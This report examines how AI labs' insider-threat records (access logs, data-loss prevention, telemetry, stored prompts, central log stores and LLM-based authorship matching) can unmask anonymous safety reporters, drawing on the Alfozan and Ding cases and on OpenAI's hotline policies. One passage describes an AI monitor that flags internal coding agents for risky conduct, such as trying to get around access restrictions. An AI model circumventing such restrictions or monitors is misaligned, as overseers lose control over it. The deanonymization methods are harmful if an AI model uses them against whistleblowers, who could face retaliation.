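# Insider-threat monitoring, leak investigations and whistleblower anonymity at AI labs

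## Why AI labs monitor staff and why they promise anonymity

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, keep detailed records of what their employees open, send and type at work. They do this mainly because of the insider threat, which is the risk that someone with legitimate access will steal, leak or sabotage company information or systems, on purpose or by mistake. The labs also tell employees that they can raise safety concerns anonymously. There are good reasons for both practices, but they conflict, because the records a lab keeps to catch a thief can also identify the author of a complaint.

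Suppose a researcher at an AI lab thinks her team cut a safety test short to meet a launch date. The lab has a reporting channel (a hotline, web form or mailbox for such concerns) run by an outside vendor. She opens the vendor's form on her company laptop, leaves the name field empty and submits a report. As promised, the vendor stores no name and forwards only the text. But her laptop also runs software that sends the security team a record of programs run and sites visited, known as endpoint telemetry. That record now includes her account, the vendor's web address and the time of her visit. If two other employees opened the same page that week, anyone at the company who has the report and can search the telemetry can narrow the possible senders to three people, and probably to one by asking which of them worked on the test.

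Those three people are the candidate set, meaning the people who could have written the report according to the available records. Nobody had to break into the reporting channel to identify them, and the vendor did nothing wrong.

### Anonymity, confidentiality, reports and leaks

A report is anonymous if the recipient does not know who wrote it, and confidential if the recipient knows but promises not to tell others. Confidentiality fails when the recipient talks, by choice or because somebody with authority makes them, but anonymity can fail even if the recipient says nothing, because others may be able to work out who wrote the report from other information. The vendor in the example can promise to keep quiet and then do so, but it can't promise that the researcher's employer has no other way of identifying her, since the telemetry belongs to the employer.

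Anonymity also comes in degrees. Here, "reporter" always means a person who raises a safety concern, not a journalist. A reporter who leaves the name field blank has a good deal of anonymity if three thousand people could have written the report, but very little if only three could have.

A leak is company information reaching someone whom the company has not authorised to have it, and a leak investigation is an inquiry into who passed it on. Leaks and reports can overlap. Writing to the hotline is only a report and selling source code to a competitor is only a leak, but an employee who hands a journalist an internal document about a skipped safety test has done both, and the company and the employee will probably describe the act differently. OpenAI, for instance, defended its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 by saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information,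 as Geo News reported in *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). The law also recognises protected disclosures, which an employer may not punish someone for making. These include some leaks and exclude some reports.

### What a lab has to lose

The most valuable thing a lab owns is usually a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the research and computing that produced it. Model designs, training methods and code are also valuable, and they can be easier to take, since a good training method may fit in a memo or come up in a meeting.

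Theft of this kind leaves the original weights in place, so nothing is visibly missing. An employee who has permission to open a file also doesn't need to break in to copy it. The remaining evidence is an access log, a record of which account opened which file, system or message, and when. A lab may also run data-loss prevention, software that inspects files and messages leaving the company and blocks or flags some of them. Since the lab can't know in advance whose activity it will need to reconstruct, it has to keep the access log for everybody, even if only one employee in several thousand is a thief.

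A lab could instead let each person see only what their own work requires, but labs have been reluctant to do this fully. Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV, described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to keep a fairly open research culture, which attracts staff and helps ideas develop. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's disorder may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now read through that much material. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict controls and that the shared one does not contain the weights. Still, when more people can legitimately open a file, access controls protect it less and the lab depends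 more on knowing who opened it.

Another reason to log what staff accounts do is that the person using one may not be staff. According to the same story, the security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers used a rival model from Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. Inside the network, an intruder using an employee's account looks much like the employee. A lab that stopped monitoring its staff would therefore stop seeing such intruders too, and any proposal to protect whistleblowers by recording less has to address that.

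### The recorder behind the television

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The US Department of Justice announced in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that he was charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. The account below comes largely from the prosecutors, and no court has yet tested it.

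On about 30 September, OpenAI personnel found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. The device was a small microcontroller with a microphone, of a kind Amazon lists for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026).

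OpenAI used camera footage to link the device to Alfozan. The room had no camera in late September, but cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed him near it on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. By early October the room had a camera, and prosecutors say it filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October. OpenAI's security staff later found a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet and identification, as Anews reported in *Former OpenAI engineer booked flight to Saudi Arabia before arrest* (2026).

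The other evidence consists of searches and chatbot prompts. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used an internal productivity tool to look up building addresses, conference room capacities, meeting calendars, and where executives met outside partners. In a later memorandum, which CBS News described in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, they added internal searches about meetings between OpenAI and Saudi officials. They also pointed to a chatbot account associated with his wife, from which somebody had asked how to build a continuous recorder, listen live and encrypt a memory card. The complaint does not accuse her of an offence or allege that she wrote the prompts.

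OpenAI said publicly that it had used its own AI product to identify the employee, though it sells that product and so has a commercial reason to praise it. It gave the Los Angeles Times no further detail, so it's hard to say what the AI contributed beyond the footage and the search history.

A prosecutor has since told the court that investigators found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week before the hearing, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, but at the hearing the prosecutor said there was trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse said "there is no spy story" before the court for now and ordered his release on a $1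 million bond. On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to revoke that release, citing his ties to Saudi Arabia, and a hearing was set for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. One of his lawyers expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". The trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

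According to prosecutors, the case began when somebody found an object, and investigators used the records afterwards. Data-loss prevention has nothing to inspect when a recorder saves sound to its own memory card. The case is therefore decent evidence for keeping footage and search histories that investigators can go back to, but weaker evidence for software that scans everybody's activity all day.

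Access records also help a lab establish what a spy or suspected spy did not touch, since it can't rely on his own account. OpenAI also announced that it had no indication of Alfozan improperly accessing or taking weights, source code or customer data. Without good access logs, a statement like that is weak evidence that nothing was taken.

### The engineer with the personal account

Linwei Ding worked at Google from 2019. In March 2024 federal authorities arrested him, and a grand jury indicted him on four counts of theft of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The indictment alleged that he took proprietary information while secretly working for two technology companies based in China.

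Ding allegedly copied company files into the Apple Notes app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account, according to SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024), which compiled reporting from several other outlets. This escaped detection for a while, possibly because a PDF made from pasted notes no longer looks much like the original file. Google apparently noticed in December 2023, and a company investigator interviewed him. Ding resigned and bought a one-way ticket to Beijing, and Google went to the FBI, which arrested him. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in the case, which by then concerned thousands of pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology.

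Google's own inquiry does seem to have started the case against Ding, which makes it a stronger argument for monitoring than Alfozan's. Google has not said publicly, at least in SFist's account, which record led it to Ding. But if nobody at Google had been able to reconstruct what he had copied, it is hard to see what the company would have taken to the FBI.

Prosecutors alleged that another employee swiped Ding's badge at Google's offices so that he would appear to be at work in California when he was in China. A badge log records which badge was used, so an investigator has to infer who was holding it. The chatbot account in the Alfozan case raises the same problem, since the account is associated with one person and prosecutors attribute the project to another. If an investigator assumes that the person named in a log did what it records, an innocent employee who turns up in a candidate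 set may have trouble proving otherwise.

Two cases can't establish how common insider theft is at AI companies. Both involve people who were caught, and nobody can count those who weren't. The public accounts of the two cases don't describe stolen weights either. But the cases make it hard to argue that the insider threat is a pretext. Google lost documents to an employee, and if prosecutors are right about the 540 recordings, OpenAI's executives were being recorded. A security chief would struggle to justify discarding the logs to protect hypothetical whistleblowers.

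### Who else could have known

The argument for anonymity starts from the fact that when a lab tests a model poorly, the people who know are the staff who did the testing. The lab decides how long to test a model, which version to test, what to do with a bad result, and whether to document any of this for outsiders.

*Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases compiled by AIWI, an organisation that helps AI insiders who want to speak up, includes several disclosures of facts that users could not have discovered themselves. In April 2025 eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing process said the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. They also said that testers had sometimes examined earlier versions of a model instead of the one the company released. In August 2025 a Meta employee disclosed an internal document of about 200 pages that allowed the company's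 chatbots to engage children in romantic or sensual conversation. Parents might have come across one such conversation, but they couldn't have known that Meta's legal and engineering staff had approved the policy that allowed it.

The xAI case from September 2025 illustrates how hard it can be to interpret a company's figures without information from insiders. AIWI records that xAI sent no reports in 2024 to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, while other companies sent about 67,000 reports related to AI. The figure alone does not show whether xAI had anything to report. More than thirty current and former workers said they had seen users ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, for such material, and that in some cases Grok had produced it.

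Even if insiders are often the only witnesses, that doesn't explain why they need anonymity rather than a firm rule against punishing them. The usual explanation is fear of retaliation. The Signals Network, a partner organisation that AIWI quotes, says this fear is why many people choose to report anonymously. Its judgement deserves some weight because it works with whistleblowers professionally, but it gives no figures.

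This fear could deter reporting because the benefit of a report goes mostly to other people, such as a model's users or the public, while the reporter alone bears the harm of exposure. If the researcher in the opening example values getting the problem looked at as 1, and counts the loss of her job and her standing in the field as 20, a one-in-twenty chance that the company identifies and punishes her cancels the benefit. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate a real imbalance. A rule against retaliation lowers the chance that a reporter who is identified will be punished. Anonymity lowers the chance that she is identified at all, which matters a good deal if she doubts that the rule will protect her.

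On this account, her own estimate of the risk deters her, largely regardless of whether anyone in security ever runs the search. She knows that the laptop records her visits, and she can't check who looks at the records, so a lab with scrupulous security staff may silence her as effectively as a lab with vindictive ones. She could use her own phone, on her own connection, at home, but only some people will think of that. A channel that is safe only for those who do will tend to receive reports from the cautious and the technically minded, and to miss or expose everyone else.

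### Sixteen cases out of thirty

AIWI's collection includes 30 "selected" anonymous disclosures from between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of which the organisation classed as concerning AI safety. It says anonymous disclosures in that year outnumbered all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade.

This catalogue is useful, but AIWI doesn't say how it selected the thirty disclosures, so we can't use the ratio of 16 to 30 to estimate what share of anonymous disclosures concern safety. The safety label is also broad enough to include slow progress in financing Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics. About half of the sixteen would remain if we counted only disclosures about how a model behaves, how a company tests it or what safeguards surround it. Seven of the sixteen concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. These figures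 are a poor basis for ranking the companies, since a lab might produce few disclosures because it has few problems, because its staff are afraid, or because journalists cover it less.

Some of the sources were from outside the AI labs. The account of xAI's $200 million Pentagon contract came from a former Pentagon contracting official. The sources in the Anthropic case included senior officials in the Pentagon and the administration, and the subpoena story came largely from nonprofit leaders who gave their names.

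Most of these disclosures went to the press. A journalist who writes that six people familiar with a matter confirmed it ordinarily knows who the six are, so by the definitions above those sources had confidentiality. They were anonymous only to readers and to employers who had not identified them. The cases therefore provide little evidence about hotlines, where the recipient might not know who made the report. A hotline report that a lab handled well would also normally leave no public trace, so it would not appear in a collection like this one.

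The catalogue does support the more modest claim that disclosures by unnamed people have had consequences. Meta confirmed that its chatbot document was real and revised it, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. AIWI also lists a French police raid on xAI's offices that came days after the Washington Post published an account by former employees, but the timing alone doesn't show that the story caused the raid.

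### When the concern is about security

Reporting on OpenAI suggests that the conflict between logging and anonymity doesn't divide neatly into security teams on one side and safety researchers on the other. Even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, some employees were complaining about the company's security, according to the five people who spoke to Reuters. They told senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get at sensitive technology relatively easily. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, wrote a memo on the danger of Chinese infiltration. He shared it with some board members after an outsider had broken in and taken details about the GPT-4 model. OpenAI said that the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company,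 and it maintains that it invests heavily in security.

These employees spoke to their own leadership, who by their account did not do enough. More anonymity, such as through a better hotline, would not have fixed that. But the public learned of the warnings largely because people talked anonymously to a news agency, and they were describing faults that a security team would very much want to hear about. Their complaints seem to recommend tighter monitoring, but if OpenAI tightened it in response, identifying them would also become easier.

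## What security records can reveal about an anonymous reporter

The researcher who reported a shortened safety test left a trace in her laptop's list of visited sites. A large lab keeps several other kinds of record, and most would contain something about her too. Labs don't publish complete lists of what they collect. The public evidence comes from a job advert, court papers, press reports and an accident at Meta. For some tools, the only basis is general knowledge of how companies use them.

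### Files opened and files sent

An access log usually also records what the account did with a file, such as viewing or downloading it. Security staff look for entries that don't fit the person's job. Such entries can help catch the kind of misuse described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. Prosecutors accused three men, two of them former Twitter employees, of taking part in a scheme to access users' private account information and pass it to Saudi officials. Employees may have permission to open users' accounts, so the main sign of misuse is that they opened accounts they had no work reason to open.

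The same log lists everyone who opened a document that a safety report relies on, and this can narrow down who wrote the report even if it doesn't attach or name the document. Suppose the researcher writes that a test planned for ten days ran for four, and only one spreadsheet contains both figures. Investigators can then treat the people who opened that spreadsheet as the possible sources.

An access log does not record why someone opened an email, so an accidental click produces the same entry as a deliberate one. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 clicked on a sensitive email by accident and told an executive so.

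Data-loss prevention software can check attachments, uploads and text pasted into web pages. It compares this material with patterns, such as a "confidential" marking, and with digital fingerprints of known files, which are short codes computed from passages so that the same passage produces the same code elsewhere. This works well when somebody sends out a recognisable file, but less well when the content changes form, as it did when Linwei Ding allegedly turned pasted notes into PDFs. The software may also miss content that never passes through a company device. Prosecutors who accuse the engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan of bugging an OpenAI conference room say they found a photograph of a confidential term sheet on his phone. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reported that, according to prosecutors, he also seems to have uploaded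 some recordings to Dropbox.

Quoting an internal document makes a report more credible but also makes an alert more likely. If the researcher pastes two paragraphs of a memo into the hotline form to prove her point, the software may treat her report as confidential text leaving the company. It may block the form, or let it through and store an alert with her account, the destination and the matching passage. The security team would then have part of the report before the vendor had forwarded any of it.

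### The laptop and the network

Endpoint telemetry can also record which files appeared on a device and what somebody plugged into it. This helps security staff find malicious software and bulk copying to a memory stick. The same data can reveal the name of a reporter's draft, when she saved it, and her visit to the hotline.

Some companies record much more than that. In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it would install software to capture their keystrokes, clicks, mouse movements and periodic screenshots in certain work apps and websites, according to Artvoice's *Meta Is Recording Its Employees’ Keystrokes And Mouse Clicks To Train AI*, which relayed a Reuters report. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents to use computers. It said it would not use the data to judge performance and had safeguards for sensitive content. But even if a company doesn't collect keystrokes for security,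 the record can contain a draft word for word, including sentences the writer deleted.

In June an internal security notice at Meta said that employee data in 45,000 database tables had become visible to anyone working there. The data included full prompts, private conversations and performance records, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta's Creepy Model Capability Program Unmasked as Security Glitch Exposes 1000s*. Meta's chief technology officer, who had promised tight control, admitted that the rollout fell short of the company's privacy review. NDTV's *Meta To Stop Tracking Mouse Movements, Keystrokes Of Employees* reported that Meta paused the programme but intended to restart it later, and that the company said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed anything. Nobody has alleged that the exposure identified a whistleblower. But a rule that kept only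 the security team from seeing reporters' identities would have offered little protection here, because for a time any employee could have viewed the data.

The company's network also produces records. When a laptop opens a website, it first looks up the site's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). A company that runs the DNS server can store every request with the device and the time, and firewalls can record how much data went to each destination. These records help detect a large upload to an unfamiliar destination, or malicious software contacting whoever controls it. Encryption normally hides the text of a web form from the network but often leaves the site's name visible. The company may therefore know that the researcher's laptop contacted the hotline vendor at 14:41, even if it cannot read her report in transit.

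Stricter network rules can make this sort of contact stand out more. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), citing the Financial Times, described a "deny-by-default" approach within OpenAI's internal systems, which blocks internet connections unless someone has approved them. This is a strong defence against theft because a thief who has copied the weights still needs somewhere to send them. But staff can open a hotline's website on those systems only if someone has approved its address, and a blocked attempt would ordinarily leave a log entry too.

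### Messages, doors and cameras

Email and Slack archives contain the text of messages, along with the sender, recipients and time. Investigators can search them for contact with a competitor or for secrets sent to the wrong place. OpenAI's archives may also have included a lot of technical material, since the company used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, according to the Reuters story carried by NDTV.

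These archives are dangerous for a reporter because people who file a formal report have often complained informally first. If the researcher told her manager in March that four days of testing wasn't enough, and an unsigned report makes the same point in April, a search for the topic will find her quickly. Hundreds of people may have read the test plan, but perhaps only three objected to it in writing. Companies do search such material when they suspect someone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the memo about OpenAI's security, claims the company searched his "digital artifacts" before firing him, according to Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*.

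A badge record shows which badge was used at which door, and when. It can reveal entry at odd hours, or a badge used in one city while its owner's account logs in from another. But someone other than the owner may have used the badge, as in the Ding case. Cameras help identify the person, as do the fingerprint scans that OpenAI reportedly introduced for sensitive labs.

Door records alone will rarely point to the author of a report. They are useful when the report describes something that happened in a particular place. If it repeats a remark from a meeting, investigators can use door records and calendar entries to list who could have heard it. Door records can also place a researcher at her desk when her laptop contacted the hotline, which makes it harder for her to say that somebody else was using it.

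### Questions to an AI assistant

Stored prompts are a newer record and possibly the most revealing, because people explain to an AI assistant what they are trying to find out. An access log might show that the researcher opened a test plan, but not that she asked the assistant whether anyone had approved ending the test early, which a stored prompt might show.

The internal searches in the Alfozan case included prompts of this sort. Prosecutors say he used Codex, an OpenAI tool, and wanted any internal context on a meeting with Saudi officials, such as Slack messages, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relayed the Financial Times. Someone had evidently kept the wording of his queries, because the complaint quotes phrases from them, including "leadership and exec", according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee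 for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. Records can also show exactly when a prompt was entered. In an unrelated case against two dismissed government contractors, court papers date one man's AI prompts to the minute, according to PC Gamer's *Two men have been arrested for attempting to destroy government databases*.

In the Alfozan case, prompts from the chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife included the unique network identifier of the recorder that OpenAI found, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. If that is right, the identifier links the chatbot conversation to the recorder. A safety report can also contain an identifying detail that its author doesn't notice, such as the number of a training run, a score to four decimal places, or an error message that appeared on only one person's screen.

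OpenAI also routinely reviews conversations with its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an AI monitor that receives the full conversation history, including the employee's messages, and reviews it within 30 minutes of the session's end. Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions and left less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many from deliberate tests, and these went to human reviewers on OpenAI's safety oversight and security investigation teams.

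The monitor looks mainly for agents that misbehave, and OpenAI says that people see only the conversations that appear problematic. This limits how much human reviewers read, but it probably gives less protection to someone whose concern is about an agent. OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported through internal channels. To check this, the company presumably had to match reports with conversations. Those reports may not have been anonymous, but if an employee anonymously reports that an agent tried to get around an access restriction, the conversation has one human user, who may well be the reporter.

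### One store for all the records

These records usually start out in separate systems, and an investigator might have to request them from several departments and give each a reason. A central log system, usually called a SIEM (security information and event management) system, removes much of that work. It copies events from the other systems into one searchable store and converts them to a common format, so that a badge number, an email address and a laptop's serial number can all be traced to the same person. An analyst can then search for everyone who opened a given document and later connected to a given website.

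OpenAI was building towards this by early 2024, judging by a job advert described in MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. The company wanted an insider-threat investigator to correlate data from various sources, help set up data-loss prevention and conduct discreet investigations with legal and HR. Candidates had to know SIEM and user behavior analytics tools. The advert is evidence only of what OpenAI wanted at the time, and the company may have built something different since.

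Behaviour analytics software scores how unusual an account's activity is. It estimates what is normal for an employee from her own history, and often from that of colleagues in similar jobs, then adds points for departures from it. If the researcher opens an average of 8 documents a day, with a standard deviation of 4, a day on which she opens 40 is eight standard deviations above her average. If she also works late and reads another team's files, her total score may cross the threshold for review by an analyst.

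A conscientious reporter does much the same things as a thief, such as reading outside her usual area, collecting documents and taking extracts. The risk score reflects these actions but not her reasons. An analyst might therefore open a case on her before she has reported anything, then connect her to the anonymous report when it arrives. This is plausible, but it isn't a documented case at an AI lab.

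If the hotline keeps no metadata (no network address, time of visit or device details), nobody can get those details from the vendor by hacking, suing or pressuring it. But the vendor can delete only its own copy. The reporter's visit may still appear in the laptop's telemetry and the DNS records, her draft in an alert or a stored prompt, and the documents she consulted in the access log. The company also knows roughly when it received the report, so an analyst knows where in those records to start.

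### Two lists with one name in common

Two records can quickly narrow the search for an anonymous reporter. In a hypothetical lab with 4,000 staff, 120 people opened the document that a report relies on, and 25 visited the hotline site that month. The reporter is in both groups, so there are at most 25 candidates.

Neither list on its own does much to identify the reporter. A person picked at random has less than a 1% chance of being her if picked from those who opened the document, and a 4% chance if picked from the hotline visitors. But an investigator who can search both lists would look for people who appear on both.

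Apart from the reporter there are 3,999 staff, of whom 119 opened the document and 24 visited the site. If reading the document has nothing to do with visiting the site, each innocent visitor has a chance of 119/3,999, or about 3%, of also being on the document list. The expected number of innocent people in the overlap is therefore

24 × 119 / 3,999 ≈ 0.71.

The reporter has about a 48% chance of being the only person in the overlap, a 36% chance of sharing it with one other person, and a 16% chance of sharing it with two or more. An investigator who picked a name at random from the overlap would be right about 71% of the time.

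The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the two groups are otherwise independent. An alarming test result may itself prompt people who read it to visit the hotline site, or a manager may have sent the same team a reminder about the hotline. If readers of the document are five times as likely as other staff to visit the site, the expected number of innocent people in the overlap rises to about 3.2, and the chance that the reporter is the only person in it falls to about 4%. This makes her harder to identify, but it also puts about three other people under suspicion, some of whom may have looked at the form and decided against using it.

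Readers of the document may also be less likely than others to visit the hotline site, for example if most visits that month came from a sales office with a bullying problem, where nobody reads test plans. If readers are only a fifth as likely to visit, the reporter is the only person in both groups about 86% of the time. Knowing the date has a similar effect. If only three of the 25 visits, including hers, fell on the day the report arrived, she is the only person in both groups about 94% of the time, even if reading the document and visiting the site are independent.

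| Invented assumption | Expected innocent people in the overlap | Chance the reporter is alone |
|---|---|---|
| Groups otherwise independent | 0.71 | 48% |
| Readers five times as likely to visit | 3.2 | 4% |
| Readers one-fifth as likely to visit | 0.15 | 86% |
| Independent, with 3 visits on the day of the report | 0.06 | 94% |

These figures all assume that the reporter is on both lists. Suppose she read the document but never appears among the hotline visitors, perhaps because a colleague outside the company submitted the report. Then none of the 25 visitors is the reporter. If the groups are independent, there is still about a 36% chance that exactly one visitor also opened the document, and that person would look just as guilty as the real reporter does in the original example. An investigator can't tell the two situations apart from the number of names, so a single name in the overlap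 is weaker evidence than it will probably seem.

### When fewer people can open the document

OpenAI has moved away from the openness that its shared code repository allowed. The company and one of Reuters' sources say it has restricted access to sensitive work.

According to SiliconANGLE, by mid-2025 OpenAI was using "tenting", which lets only people formally admitted to a project see its information. The company applied this to work on the o1 model and separated code, data and even conversations between teams. One person said that at first "you either had everything or nothing", though access later became more selective. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that researchers see the bugging case as another reason for AI companies to tighten employees' access to sensitive information.

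The case for compartments is strong because letting 20 people open a design document, instead of 4,000, leaves far fewer employees who could steal it and far fewer accounts worth hijacking. But this limit also means that only those 20 people could have written a report based on the document, unless one of them passed it on. The company can get their names from the list of project members without searching any logs.

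If the worked example involved such a tent, 20 people, including the reporter, might have opened the document. With everything else unchanged, including the 25 hotline visitors and the independence of the two groups, the expected number of innocent people in the overlap would fall from 0.71 to about 0.11, and the chance that the reporter is alone in it would rise from 48% to about 89%.

The secrets that a lab guards most closely are also the ones its staff can least safely report on. This seems hard to avoid, because the short access list that protects a secret also narrows the search for whoever reported it. A lab would be unwise to show sensitive designs to thousands of people so that a possible whistleblower could hide among them. The short list also partly benefits the 3,980 employees who are not on it, because they can more easily show that they had nothing to do with the report.

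The number of possible reporters depends on what the report is about. Even at a lab with strict compartments, many people can know about a public launch date or a company-wide policy. But a concern about how one team tested one unreleased model will usually come from the small group with access to that work.

### Identifying the author from the text

An investigator can also examine the report itself, comparing what the author knows and how she writes with the emails, messages and documents that employees wrote under their own names. This used to take a skilled person a lot of time. Recent experiments suggest that language models can do a fair amount of this work cheaply, although none of the experiments used a hotline report or a company's archive.

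Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report the broadest tests in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers. They then gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each user's posts. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and mostly declined to guess in the remaining cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

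Another of their tests is closer to a workplace report. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and the researchers ran their agent on the 33 who discussed past research. It made 11 identifications, of which the researchers judged nine correct and two wrong, though they had to check by hand and couldn't be certain. The scientists had given no names, but some could be identified from their description of a project. An employer who knows which people ran an internal test could identify an anonymous reporter in the same way from a description of the test.

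To study larger numbers, Lermen and colleagues built a four-step system. A language model extracts personal details from a text, a search finds people with similar details, a stronger model compares the best candidates, and a last step estimates how likely the match is to be correct. They used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the system's guesses were right, it found 45.1% of the true matches. An older statistical method found 0.1%.

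A company has fewer people to consider than an attacker on the open internet, and the system did better with smaller pools. With 90% of its guesses correct, it found 55.2% of matches among 89,000 candidates and 68.3% among 1,000. But the researchers worked with people's posting histories, while a hotline report may be a single page. Users were much easier to match when their posts shared more detail. In a separate test on Reddit users who discussed films, the system found 3.1% of users whose two sets of posts had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. The researchers also acknowledge that the forum users who had linked their accounts were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay hidden.

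Their formula for wrong matches is useful for thinking about a lab. Let π be the probability that the true author is among the people whose writing the company compares. When the author is among them, the system names the right person at rate T and a wrong person at rate M. When the author is absent, it still names somebody at rate F. The share of its accusations that are correct is

πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

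With invented rates of T = 0.60, M = 0.05 and F = 0.10, about 92% of accusations are correct if the author is certainly among the candidates. That falls to 80% if there is an even chance that the author is among them, and to about 39% if the chance is one in ten, although the system behaves the same way in each case. So a company that compares a report only with the writing of current staff will trust the result too much if a contractor or former employee may have written it.

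Writing style alone seems to be weaker evidence. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested a method that combines measurements such as word variety and sentence length with the judgement of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The test used news articles, half by the suspected author and half by others. Results were reported as an F1 score, which combines the share of the author's texts that the method finds with the share of its attributions that are right. A perfect score is 1. With one suspect, the method scored 0.827 when it had 500 samples of that person's writing and 0.674 when it had only 10.

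The score fell from 0.595 with three suspects to 0.363 with ten, even with 500 samples for each. When the method had to find candidates in a database instead of working from a list of suspects, its first choice was correct 7.8% of the time. News articles may be a hard case, because they tend towards a common formal style. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, describes another method that did better in 2024, with about 85% accuracy among ten authors on film reviews and blogs. It also mentions work on computer code that picked the right author from among hundreds about two-thirds of the time. That might concern a lab's engineers, who leave large amounts of code under their own names.

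A Slack archive could easily supply a few hundred samples per person, and Zhang and Zhang found that extra samples stopped helping much at around 300. A lab could therefore probably match their better results for a single suspect, if chat messages work as well as news articles do. But false matches become a problem when the lab tests everyone in a small group. An F1 score of 0.827 on their evenly divided test set would mean that the method wrongly attributes about 17% of other people's texts to the suspect, if its errors split evenly between misses and false matches. Applied to each person in a group of 20, it would probably pick out the reporter, along with about three of her colleagues. It is hard to see how those colleagues could prove that they didn't write the anonymous text.

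## What the labs' anonymity promises cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly promise that their anonymous hotlines won't reveal who made a report. A company may still be able to identify that person by other means, such as the access logs, stored prompts and old messages it already holds. OpenAI used to promise not to do this, but that promise is missing from its current policy.

### What OpenAI says it cannot see

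In its *Raising Concerns Policy* of 12 January, OpenAI (2026) tells staff who report anonymously through its Integrity Line that the company has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". The hotline takes written and spoken reports and lets the company exchange messages with people who report anonymously. It opened in April 2024, according to the web page on which OpenAI (2026) introduces the policy. In July 2026 that page still carried the January version.

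The policy doesn't define "the metadata". In context, it most naturally means the hotline platform's records of a visit, not OpenAI's own records of it, such as endpoint telemetry. An employee could easily take the sentence to mean that the company can't find out who she is, but OpenAI doesn't claim that much.

Employees, interns and contractors can use the line to report misconduct or what the policy calls AI Safety Concerns, meaning good-faith worries that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The promise of anonymity applies only to the line. Someone who goes to a manager, HR or the legal team instead gets confidentiality, which means OpenAI shares what they say with a limited number of people who need to know.

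OpenAI also says that safety concerns are often best raised through normal business discussions, and it offers the hotline for concerns that need more attention or that someone is uncomfortable raising openly. This is sensible advice for getting a technical problem fixed, but an employee who follows it will often have made her argument under her own name before she makes it anonymously, as the researcher in the earlier example did.

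An appendix changes the terms for some countries. In Korea, OpenAI may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment. In the EU, unless the law requires disclosure, OpenAI promises not to reveal a reporter's identity, or information from which others could deduce it, to anyone but "authorized personnel" without the reporter's explicit consent. A researcher in San Francisco has no such written promise. The EU promise is the only part of the policy that deals with deduction, but it restricts whom OpenAI may tell and doesn't stop an authorised person from working out the reporter's name.

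### The ban that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI's previous policy (2024) prohibited personnel from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who reported anonymously through the Integrity Line. The 2026 policy is longer, at 13 pages instead of three, but has no such sentence.

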